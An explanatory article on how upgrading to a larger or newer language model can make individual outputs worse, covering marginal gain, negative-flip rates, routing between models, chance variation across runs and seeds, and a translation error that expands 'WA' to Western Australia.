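# Severe regressions when a larger language model replaces a smaller one: wrong entity resolution and meaning drift

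## What it means for a better model to give a worse answer

When a service replaces its large language model with a larger or newer one (an upgrade), the average quality of its outputs usually rises, but some individual outputs get worse, and a few get much worse. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine translation, examines such cases and suggests, based on two worked examples, that many of the worst come from two kinds of rare error. In wrong entity resolution, the larger model expands or links a name or abbreviation to the wrong person, place or thing. In meaning drift, it rewords the text fluently but loses the meaning of the source.

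In an invented example of the first kind, Cleveland State University wants a Spanish version of a notice that reads "CSU will close its library on Friday". The smaller of two models keeps the abbreviation and gives "CSU cerrará su biblioteca el viernes". The larger one gives "La Universidad Estatal de Colorado cerrará su biblioteca el viernes", which names the wrong university. Its Spanish is arguably better because it spells out the name, but anyone who relies on the translation will think that a library in Colorado is closing.

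Suppose a grader gives the first translation 84 points out of 100 and the second 70. The gain on this input is 70 − 84 = −14. For any input x,

g(x) = q_large(x) − q_small(x)

where q is the quality score of each model's output on x. Luo and colleagues call this the marginal gain. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, had already used the same subtraction, new version minus old, for generated text in general. They left the choice of score open, since a summary needs a different yardstick from a translation.

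Improvements can also be large. In one real pair from the translation study, the smaller model left the English word "halfway" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The larger model translated the whole sentence, and the score rose from 74.59 to 99.95. Improvements like that raise the average and can easily hide a case like the library notice. The table below gives invented scores for ten inputs, with the notice as number 5.

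| Input | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 88 | +10 |
| 2 | 85 | 91 | +6 |
| 3 | 62 | 81 | +19 |
| 4 | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| 5 (library notice) | 84 | 70 | −14 |
| 6 | 71 | 86 | +15 |
| 7 | 88 | 92 | +4 |
| 8 | 93 | 92 | −1 |
| 9 | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| 10 | 69 | 79 | +10 |
| Mean | 80 | 86 | +6 |

Anyone who sees only the bottom row would upgrade. A model that added exactly 6 points to every input would produce the same bottom row, so the loss on input 5 can't be detected from it. Even if the larger model had scored 30 on the notice, a far bigger loss, the mean gain would still be 2 points. In a test set of a thousand inputs, a single loss of 14 points moves the mean by about a hundredth of a point. Finding such a case requires scoring both models on the same inputs and keeping the individual differences. The same pattern appears in real scores from the translation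 study, where the larger model gained nearly 6 points on average on randomly chosen requests but lost 5 or more on about 7% of them.

From here on, a regression is any input on which the gain is negative, whatever the average gain. The term comes from software engineering, where it means that something works less well after an update, and is unrelated to statistical regression. The table has two regressions, inputs 5 and 8, which don't matter equally. Luo and colleagues count a difference of up to half a point as a tie, a larger drop of less than 5 points as a minor loss, and a drop of 5 points or more as a severe loss. Input 5 is therefore a severe loss and input 8 a minor one. The 5-point threshold is a convention, but some threshold is necessary. Echterhoff and colleagues report the share of inputs that regress and the average size of the drop. For this table, those would be 20% and 7.5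 points, an average that describes neither input.

### Replacing the old model, or routing around it

How many people meet a regression depends on how the larger model enters the service. The simplest way is full replacement, in which the old model is removed and every request goes to the new one, so every regression reaches whoever sent the request. ChatGPT is going through a full replacement in 2026. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), a Spanish news report, gives 23 December as the date on which GPT-5.6 leaves, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of the old model were calling its replacement inferior. Such complaints are a poor measure of how many outputs got worse, because people who noticed nothing rarely post about it.

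The other way is routing. The service keeps both models running and decides for each request which of them will serve it. The usual reason is cost. In the translation study the smaller model had 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the larger one 8 billion, and the service could afford to send only a fixed share of requests, say 30%, to the larger. Write z(x) = 1 if request x goes to the larger model and 0 if it stays with the smaller. The average quality of the whole service is then

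mean of q_small(x) + mean of z(x) · g(x)

The router cannot change the first term, so to make the best use of its budget it should pick the requests with the highest gains. These are not necessarily the ones the smaller model handles worst, since both models may handle a hard sentence badly. In the table, a perfect router with a 30% budget would send inputs 3 and 6 and one of the two inputs with a gain of 10 to the larger model. The service's mean would rise from 80 to 84.4, most of the way to 86, and the library notice would stay with the smaller model. With an unlimited budget, the router would send everything except inputs 5 and 8 and reach a mean of 87.5, which is higher than full replacement achieves.

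A router can't compute the gains beforehand, though, because that takes an output from each model and a way to score both. Luo and colleagues trained a router to predict the gain using the smaller model's internal state after it has read the request but before it writes anything. The router sends a request to the larger model if the predicted gain is above a threshold. If it overestimates the gain for the library notice enough to pass that threshold, the larger model handles the notice and the customer gets Colorado, just as under full replacement.

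OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a router that works on different principles. It chooses between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit cues such as a request to think hard. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many people blamed the router when the launch disappointed. Some of the models behind it were weaker and cheaper than others, so a user could get a poor answer because the request never reached the strong one. This is a missed gain rather than a regression, in which the request reaches the stronger model and gets a worse answer than the weaker model would have given.

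### Negative flips, and two ways of counting them

Many tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, are scored only as right or wrong, so q is 1 or 0 and the gain can only be +1, 0 or −1. A gain of −1 is called a negative flip, which means the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. A gain of +1 is a positive flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the term "negative flip" for image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models.

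The change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so accuracy hides negative flips just as the mean hides input 5. If 80 points counts as a pass in the table, the smaller model passes six inputs and the larger one passes eight. That gain of two comes from three positive flips minus one negative flip, the library notice.

Researchers turn the count of negative flips into a rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs:

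flip rate over all inputs = (old right and new wrong) ÷ (all inputs)

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the inputs that the old model got right:

flip rate over old successes = (old right and new wrong) ÷ (old right)

For the table, the first formula gives 1 in 10, or 10%, and the second gives 1 in 6, or about 17%. The two results can differ more in real cases. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, two openly released models, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The old model got 1,245 right, and the new one missed 365 of those. That is 12.2% of all questions and 29.3% of the ones the old model got right, even though the update raised overall accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

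Both figures are correct. The 12.2% is the share of all inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, while the 29.3% is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. The second equals the first divided by the old model's accuracy, so the two are close when the old model was almost always right and diverge as its accuracy falls. Flip rates from different papers can't be compared without checking their denominators. Xie and colleagues divide by all inputs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which would be 70.7% for the Qwen update.

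If the two models' errors were independent, the new model would miss the questions the old model got right as often as it misses any others, which for Qwen3 on these questions is about 56% of the time. Yan and colleagues divide the rate at which the new model actually misses those questions by this expected rate, and call the result the relative flip rate. For the Qwen update it is about 52%, so the new model still lost many of the old successes, but only about half as many as it would have if the errors were independent.

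### Where the scores come from

Judging one answer worse than another requires a way to score them. Evaluators usually compare each output with a reference, which is a translation or answer written by a person. For a multiple-choice test, the reference is the answer key. Translations are harder to score because a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference, and their scores often differ from human judgments.

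Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human-rated translations to predict the rating a person would give. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) introduced one such metric, XCOMET. Its training data include about a million translations that annotators had scored from 0 (useless) to 100 (perfect), and a smaller set in which professional translators had marked individual errors. XCOMET gives each translation a score between 0 and 1 and highlights the text it classes as errors. Luo and colleagues used its largest version, compared each output with both the source and a reference, and multiplied the score by 100. A gain in their study is therefore the difference between two predicted ratings, either of which can be inaccurate.

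Quality estimation means scoring an output without a reference. XCOMET can do this too, using only the source sentence and the translation. Researchers can use references to measure regressions afterwards, but a live service has no human translation of each request to compare with, so a check that stops bad outputs before they go out has to work without a reference.

### Why a new error may weigh more than a new success

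A ten-point loss on one input and a ten-point gain on another cancel out in the average, but users may not give the two equal weight. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some old pictures that it used to label correctly, and each new error feels like a step backward.

These regressions can do more than annoy users. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The program is more accurate overall, but the doctor now makes mistakes she didn't make before, because she still relies on it for those patients.

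They tested the idea with a game in which paid online workers labeled boxes as defective or not. For each box, workers could accept an AI's recommendation or work out the right answer themselves at no profit. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and workers could make money only by learning which boxes it got wrong (all the blue squares, for instance). For some workers, an update halfway through the 150 boxes raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. They did better than before if the update introduced no new errors, but if it introduced errors on boxes where they had learned to trust the AI, they did worse than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%.

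The size of that effect depended partly on the payoffs. One wrong acceptance cancelled the gains from four correct ones, a ratio chosen to imitate high-stakes work, and milder penalties would presumably have reduced the effect. But the workers learned after every box whether they had been right, so they could adjust, while someone who orders a translation into a language they can't read gets no such feedback.

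Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users learn to cope with a model's known mistakes, so even a change from one wrong answer to another can cause them problems. An editor at the invented university might know that the old model leaves abbreviations alone, and so search each translation for capital letters and write out the names by hand. After the upgrade, the editor's search finds nothing to fix in the library notice, and the editor sends out the Colorado version.

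*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that new errors do harm because they are strange, as when a strong model looks less trustworthy after failing on something easy. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid money for the chance to use it. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the participants had used an earlier version of the tool, so they had no habits for a new error to upset, and the experiment therefore doesn't address the doctor's problem.

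## How often upgrades make individual outputs worse

The main evidence on how often this happens in translation comes from a study Luo and colleagues published in April 2026. Its two translation models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, belong to the LMT-60 family and differ mainly in size.

Both models translated 3,368 test sentences in each of four directions: English to Chinese, Chinese to English, English to Russian and Russian to English. The sentences come from the public test sets FLORES-200, WMT24++ and BOUQuET. The researchers scored the outputs with XCOMET-XXL, the largest XCOMET model, and sorted the gains into four groups.

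| Group | Gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Substantial gain | more than 0.5 |
| Tie | from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Minor loss | between −5 and −0.5 |
| Severe loss | −5 or lower |

Comparing the share of substantial improvements with the share of severe losses would unfairly favor the larger model, because an improvement of 0.6 points counts as substantial, while a loss has to reach 5 points to count as severe.

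Luo and colleagues had each router they tested send 30% of the sentences to the larger model. As a baseline, they sent 30% chosen at random. Those randomly chosen sentences gained 5.83 points on average, and 7.10% of them had severe losses.

Because the random baseline uses a random 30% of the sentences, the share of severe losses in that 30% should be close to the share that would occur if the larger model translated everything. The sample has about 1,010 sentences in each direction, or 4,040 in total, so the margin of sampling error is roughly 0.8 percentage points either way. Full replacement would therefore cause a severe loss on about one sentence in 14. A trained router's results can't be used for this estimate because its 30% isn't chosen at random.

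The estimate applies to sentences like those in the test sets. A service that mostly translates headlines full of abbreviations could have a very different rate. The 7.10% counts only losses of at least 5 points, so the share of translations that got worse by any amount is higher.

The larger model's advantage in the study is unevenly spread across sentences. Luo and colleagues calculated what a perfect router would achieve by sending the 30% of sentences with the highest gains to the larger model. Those sentences gained 19.48 points on average, which adds 5.84 points to the average across all sentences. The overall average gain was 5.83 points, so the larger model's gains and losses on the other 70% cancel out. On that 70%, the larger model is on average 1.4 points worse from Chinese to English but 3 points better from English to Russian. The same calculation gives nearly the same result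 on the study's separate medical and colloquial test sets, where the average gains were 4.32 and 4.86 points. The average gain therefore describes few of the sentences. Many users would notice no improvement, and some would get a worse translation.

### Larger models on other tasks

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) examined whether larger language models are better on every input. It studied five sizes of BERT, an early language model used mostly to classify text and much smaller than today's models. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, one BERT-Large model got 4.5% of examples wrong that one BERT-Base model got right. The reverse happened on 7% of examples, so the larger model's accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

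Xie and colleagues found almost the same rate in the same year. Moving from BERT-Base to BERT-Large caused negative flips on an average of 4.57% of examples across seven language tasks, while average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. Both rates are shares of all examples, so they are comparable. The 7.10% for translation is less comparable because it depends on the threshold Luo and colleagues chose for a severe loss.

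Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 newer models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of the small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of the large ones (at least 70 billion). The small models did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points. That share ranged from 3.9% on a set of science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

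The 7.7% is close to the 7.10% for translation only by coincidence. It is a poor forecast for any one upgrade because Hakim compared two groups of models, while an upgrade replaces one particular model with another. A single large model may fail on many problems that most large models solve, and those failures would not show up in the group average.

Hakim's explanation is that large models make mistakes by writing too much, since a longer answer has more room for error. On the 115 problems, their answers averaged 202 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 127 for the small models. To test this explanation, Hakim ran seven models on the same problems again with a limit of under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading questions. The four larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small models' accuracy fell only about 3 points from 84.4%. The larger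 models overtook the small ones on the mathematics problems and on the science and mathematics set. On BoolQ, the limit did not help, and the small models' lead grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that those questions require a model to connect several sentences, which needs a longer answer.

The experiment is good evidence that long answers cause some of the failures, but it probably overstates how many. Hakim chose the larger models partly because they tended to overthink. The problems were also ones that large models had done badly on, so almost any change to the prompt would have corrected some wrong answers. By the same logic, the small models' scores should have fallen, since they had done well on these problems. Their scores fell very little, which suggests that this selection effect does not fully explain the result.

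The explanation doesn't fit translation well, because the length of the source roughly sets the length of the output and leaves little room for rambling. Long chains of reasoning are therefore unlikely to have caused the severe losses in the translation study.

### Newer versions of the same model

The comparisons so far are mostly between models of different sizes. Many real upgrades replace a model with a newer version, which may be no larger but was trained on different data and with different methods. A regression after such an upgrade may not be caused by scale.

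Xie and colleagues found that replacing BERT-Base with a model built using new methods sometimes, but not always, caused more negative flips than replacing it with a larger BERT. Averaged over four of their tasks, the larger BERT caused negative flips on 4.0% of examples. ELECTRA, a model of similar size with a different training method, caused 4.3%, and ALBERT, which has a different design, caused 6.7%. RoBERTa, which improved on BERT's training recipe, caused 3.5%.

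Echterhoff and colleagues extended this work to large language models in their 2024 MUSCLE study. They found negative flips between several pairs of model versions and presented a training method that removed up to 40% of them. Sheng and Lu later tested five version updates on a wider range of tasks, including HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In each update, the new model failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old model had solved, roughly 6% to 10% of the set.

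*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) is the widest comparison of versions. It studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. The instructions stayed fixed and only the model changed, across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The study counts a passage as a regression if the old model gave it exactly the same grade as a human assessor and the new model gave it a different one. The passages came from two public collections, dated 2019 and 2020.

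They used two sets of instructions, UMBRELA and EXAM. Under UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. Under EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers each of several questions about the query, and the grade is calculated from those ratings.

The 28.0% regression rate that Yu and colleagues report for replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under UMBRELA cannot be the share of the old model's correct judgments that were lost, although they describe it that way. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 55.8% of passages in one collection and 60.3% in the other, so losing 28% of those matches could lower accuracy by at most 17 points. Accuracy fell by 20 points in one collection and nearly 22 in the other.

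The rates make sense as shares of all judgments, and the Llama results confirm this. Of all judgments, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and 21.8% right that Llama 3 had got wrong. That is a net gain of 15.1 points, which is between the accuracy gains of 13.0 and 16.9 points in the two collections. Dividing each regression rate by the old model's accuracy gives the share of the old model's correct judgments that the new model got wrong. The table shows both the regression rates and these shares. The last column mostly gives ranges because the study reports accuracy separately for each collection but regressions for the two together.

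| Upgrade | Instructions | Change in accuracy, 2019 / 2020 | Regressions, share of all judgments | Regressions, share of old model's correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | UMBRELA | +1.6 / −0.4 | 2.3% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | UMBRELA | +4.9 / +9.1 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | EXAM | +7.4 / +1.2 | 11.5% | 22–26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | UMBRELA | +7.3 / +3.1 | 5.7% | 10–12% |
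| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | +13.0 / +16.9 | 6.7% | 28–29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | UMBRELA | −15.4 / −10.7 | 22.6% | 38–39% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | −20.2 / −21.6 | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | +6.1 / +1.0 | 11.5% | 23–30% |

The two highest rates come from upgrades that made the average much worse, so checking the average would have caught them. Where accuracy rose in both collections, 4.8% to 11.5% of all judgments regressed. The last two rows describe the same upgrade on the same passages, so the regression rate depends on the instructions as well as the models.

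Many of these regressions are also milder than naming the wrong university. A grade of 1 where the human gave 2 counts as much as a grade of 0 where the human gave 3. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort the regressions within the Gemini Flash family by cause. Under EXAM, a third occurred because the newer model applied a stricter standard and gave a 0 to slightly relevant passages. Under UMBRELA, nearly a third occurred because the model focused on one keyword or detail and neglected the passage as a whole. These shares are rough, since the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand and Gemini 3.8 Flash had itself made some of the mistakes it sorted. But they suggest that an update can cause many regressions just by making a model a little stricter.

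### Losses that come from chance

Most of the rates above come from comparing one output of the old model with one output of the new. This can show regressions even when the models are equally good. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. If someone asks it twice and treats the second answer as the "upgrade", the first will be right and the second wrong 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. The opposite will happen just as often, so average accuracy won't change.

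A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so its answer can change between runs. Training is also partly random, because a model starts from random numbers and is given its training examples in random order. As a result, two models trained the same way on the same data will disagree on some inputs.

The early BERT studies show how large the second effect can be. Zhong and colleagues compared two BERT-Base models that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points, but the models disagreed on about 8% of MNLI examples. If the disagreements split evenly, up to 4% of examples would be negative flips without any upgrade, nearly as many as the 4.5% that seemed to come from moving to BERT-Large. Xie and colleagues similarly found that, across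 seven tasks, a new seed caused negative flips on 4.31% of examples, against 4.57% for the larger model.

To separate real losses from chance, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten copies of each model size from different seeds, fine-tuned each copy five times, and combined the five versions of each copy into one set of predictions. They could then measure how often each size gets a given example right. If nine of the ten BERT-Mini copies get an example right but only two of the ten BERT-Large copies do, accuracy on that example has fallen by 70 percentage points.

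Some drops will still be luck, so they needed to know how many to expect. They mixed the copies into two groups, each with five small models and five large ones. The groups have the same makeup, so any difference between them is chance. Subtracting one share from the other gives a lower bound:

share of examples where the larger size is truly worse ≥ share with a large drop between sizes − share with a large drop between mixed groups

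Accuracy fell by at least 40 points on 4.22% of MNLI examples between BERT-Mini and BERT-Large, and on 0.35% between the mixed groups. The difference means that BERT-Large is truly worse on at least 3.9% of examples, even though it is about 10 points more accurate overall. For the smaller step from BERT-Base to BERT-Large, the lower bound is only 1.2%, whereas comparing a single pair of models gives 4.5%. The true share could be higher, since the method gives only a minimum.

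Some of the remaining losses come from mistakes in the answer key. One researcher reread examples that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary examples, without knowing which were which. The official MNLI answer was clearly correct for 66% of these examples and 86% of the ordinary ones. Many of the losses are therefore real, and the researchers could find no pattern in them.

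Training ten copies of a modern large language model would cost far too much. A cheaper check is to ask each model the same question many times, which measures the randomness in its answers but not the randomness in its training. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each model every question ten times. It then compared the scores using a method from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has really changed. The method divides the change in a score by the change that measurement error would typically produce, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96. In this study, a reliable change required a shift of at least two correct answers in ten.

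Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Qwen 3 did reliably worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7% and reliably better on 15.3%. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, much less than the share of questions that changed in either direction. The newer Llama did worse in physics and the newer Qwen in law, as one might expect if the details of training matter more than some general weakness.

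Cacioli also tested the losses against chance, and the Qwen losses did not pass, with 254 questions reliably worse against a cutoff of 299. This probably doesn't mean the losses are noise. The cutoff is almost exactly what one would get by keeping all 560 reliable changes and tossing a coin to decide whether each was a gain or a loss. Such a test measures only whether losses outnumber gains, which would be surprising after an update that raised the average. The size of the changes is better evidence that they are real, since half of the reliable Qwen changes were shifts of at least nine answers in ten, which are almost impossible to get by luck. The Llama losses passed the test with a count of 270 questions against a cutoff of 229, but the 10.3% figure is based on a count of 206, which would not have passed.

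In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each of 900 tasks in advanced knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions 50 times on each of three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a task as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. They compared the three possible upgrades on each of the three kinds of task. The average score rose in six of these nine comparisons, but in those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of tasks got reliably worse. When they shuffled the old and new answers to each task together to remove any real difference between the models, the same procedure found essentially no reliable changes.

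These rates are probably higher than an ordinary set of requests would give. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because a task that every model always solves can't reveal a change. They rejected MMLU-Pro because only 2 of 30 sample questions had such mixed results. Some of the losses also depend on how strict the scoring is. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict rules but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. The stricter figure matters much more when another program has to read the output than when a person does.

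Xu and Wu then checked what a single run of each task would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, a single run gave 175 negative flips, while the full data showed 202 reliable regressions. Only 87 cases appeared in both. Eight of the 175 flips were on tasks where the newer model had become reliably better. Single answers were also misleading in Cacioli's Llama data, where a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable and they missed 42% of the reliable changes.

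A single run may therefore give a rough estimate of how many outputs got worse, but it is a poor guide to which ones. Even the total can be quite inaccurate. In Cacioli's Llama data, single answers showed 329 changes in either direction, compared with 425 reliable ones. In the BERT results, a single comparison gave a rate several times the proven minimum. Those models differed in random training seed as well as size, and repeating the questions can't correct for that.

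Yu and colleagues reran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed. Different passages could still have regressed in each run. The two BERT-Base models, for instance, disagreed on 8% of examples despite having nearly equal accuracy.

The translation study doesn't control for either kind of chance. Luo and colleagues report no repeated runs, alternative training seeds or decoding settings. If the models always output the most likely word, a second run would give much the same translations, but the effect of the training seed would remain. A fair test would compare two 0.6-billion-parameter translators trained from different seeds and count how often one scores at least 5 points below the other. If that happened on 5% of sentences, most of the 7.10% might have little to do with size, whereas if it happened on 1%, nearly all of it would be due to the upgrade.

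What a service can do about a bad translation depends on whether the larger model makes the error every time or only by chance, though the harm to the person who receives it is the same. If the larger model reliably turns "CSU" into Colorado State University, sending that notice to the smaller model will fix the problem. If it makes the mistake in one run out of ten, the smaller model may make some other mistake just as often, and a router trained on one run of each model will have learned partly from random variation.

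## Resolving a name or abbreviation to the wrong thing

The invented library notice resembles a real case in the translation study, where one English test sentence was the headline "Bring back oversight for WA's jails. Lives depend on it". The smaller model's Chinese translation kept the letters "WA" and scored 83.60. The larger model expanded them to Western Australia and scored 73.50. The drop of 10.10 points is about twice the threshold for a severe loss. "WA" probably means Washington State here, so even 73.50 seems high for a translation that puts the jails in Australia.

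The two translations also differ in the second sentence. The smaller model translated "lives depend on it" almost word for word, while the larger one used a compact Chinese phrase for a matter of life and death. If the scorer gave that phrase a higher score, the wrong name alone lowered the score by more than 10.10 points, and the better wording offset part of the drop.

Luo and colleagues call the expansion a clear error but don't say what "WA" stands for, and their table leaves out the reference translation. "WA" most likely means Washington State. The headline seems to come from WMT24++, which, according to *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), takes its English texts from the test set of a 2024 translation competition. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, by the competition's organizers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues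 (2024), reports that they collected the news articles in January 2024 and the social media posts in the first four months of that year.

Washington state legislators were considering jail oversight at the time. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 6189* (2024) lists a committee session on 22 January about a bill to create a board that would monitor the state's jails. "Bring back" fits too, because Washington once had such a board. According to the *Senate Bill Report*, the board's inspectors visited jails every year, and a jail that didn't fix its problems risked closure. A legislative committee recommended abolishing the board in 1986. An editorial in The Seattle Times (2025) supported a new version of the bill, pointing out that Washington had the fourth-highest rate of jail deaths in the country.

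Western Australia fits much less well. According to *The history of the Office*, by the Office of the Inspector of Custodial Services, the state set up an independent prison inspector in 2000, so it had no lost oversight to restore in 2024. The evidence is circumstantial, but nearly all of it points to Washington.

The headline itself contains little evidence of which place "WA" means. People in Western Australia also use the abbreviation when writing about prisons. The Government of Western Australia's *Report praises governance of prison confinement regimes* refers to "WA prisons", and Coast Live's *More to be done about drugs in WA prisons* quotes a politician there referring to "our state's jails". A human translator who saw only the headline could have made the same mistake.

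### Recognizing a name and recalling what it could mean

To translate "WA" correctly, a translator has to recognize it as an abbreviation, recall what it could stand for, use the context to choose a meaning, and decide whether to write out that meaning or keep the letters. Separating these steps is useful because a translation can go wrong at each one for a different reason, but nobody has shown that either model works through them in this order.

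The smaller model may have copied "WA" because it could not translate it into Chinese. Luo and colleagues note that keeping the abbreviation avoids committing to an incorrect expansion, but the same model also left "halfway" in English, where there was no abbreviation to expand.

The difference matters if a service plans to rely on the smaller model as the safe choice. A cautious model would copy unclear abbreviations and translate clear ones. A model that copies whatever it can't translate will also leave clear abbreviations untranslated, and it will write out any abbreviation for which it has learned a single meaning, even when that meaning doesn't fit. Two examples aren't enough to tell which kind of model the smaller one is.

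Much stronger models also fail to recognize names. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for a competition in translating sentences that contain names, such as those of films, books, people and places. One English sentence was a question about when the song "White Army, Black Baron" was first performed. The song's established Korean title means "The Red Army Is the Strongest". The prompt included the Korean title, but GPT-4o still translated the English one word for word. It used the right title only after a second prompt to check its own work.

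The competition's results also show how often a strong model can't recall the right name. The test set had 49,606 items, each an English sentence to translate into one of ten languages. The score was the harmonic mean of general translation quality and name accuracy. On its own, GPT-4o scored 48.89 for Chinese. If its quality score was between 80 and 100, it got only about a third of the names right.

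Lee and colleagues then added each name's entry from Wikidata, a public database that gives the names of things in many languages, with short descriptions. The Chinese score rose to 84.68. Across the ten languages, scores rose from 33–62 to 84–94. Having GPT-4o review and revise its translations added less than 2 points in every language. GPT-4o could evidently write the sentences and usually use the right name if it had one, so its main problem was not having the name.

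These results overstate how much a database would help with the headline. The organizers supplied the Wikidata entry for the thing each sentence was about, so the system never had to choose between two things with the same name. For "WA", that would mean telling the model in advance that the article is about Washington. The experiment also tested only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether larger models know more names than smaller ones.

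If GPT-4o relied on copying the English name, it should have been more accurate for names that change little between languages. Lee and colleagues checked this for German, Spanish, French and Italian and found almost no relationship between accuracy and how much a name changes, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.21. This is weak evidence against copying because a system with the correct name in its prompt would show the same pattern.

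Larger models have usually learned more names, and each meaning a model has learned for an abbreviation is another one it can wrongly choose. But the number of errors doesn't simply rise with knowledge. Suppose that 60% of the requests containing "WA" mean Washington and 40% mean Western Australia:

| What the model has learned | What it does | Requests with the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither meaning | Copies "WA" | 0% |
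| Only Western Australia | Always writes it out | 60% |
| Both meanings | Ignores the context and always writes Washington | 40% |
| Both meanings | Uses the context and chooses correctly nine times in ten | 10% |

The model with partial knowledge does worst in this example. Learning the other meaning helps, and learning to use the context helps more, but even the best model in the table gives some readers the wrong state. The model with no knowledge never does.

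### Choosing between the candidates

The models had little context in this case because each request in the study was a single sentence, so neither model saw the article under the headline. If the headline came from the news texts, the article was in the original test set, where Kocmi and colleagues kept documents whole, with about nine segments per article. An article about Washington's jails would very likely name the state or one of its counties. A service could avoid some errors of this kind by sending whole documents to the model, without changing the model itself.

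With only the headline, the best clue is "bring back", which helps only someone who knows the history of jail inspection in both states. With clues that weak, a model will probably choose the meaning that was most common in its training data. There is evidence that models do this even when the clues are strong.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can mean either a company or something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They included only names for which every model could describe both meanings. They then asked for a fact that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a top speed, and checked whether the answer was about the right thing.

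Researchers first asked each model to sort lists of these names into groups to find out which meaning it preferred. This was usually the meaning with more views on Wikipedia. The models answered about the right thing 85.4% of the time when the question was about the preferred meaning, and 74.5% of the time when it was about the other one. None of the models took a request for the date of birth "for Boeing" to be about William Boeing, who founded the company. Stating in the question what type of thing the name referred to raised the two figures to 99.0% and 85.1%, but Mixtral still replied that Boeing was a corporation and not a person.

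These errors are more surprising than the one in the headline. A company has no date of birth, so the question rules out the wrong meaning. The errors show that a model can answer about the more familiar meaning even when it has learned the right one and the question gives a clear clue.

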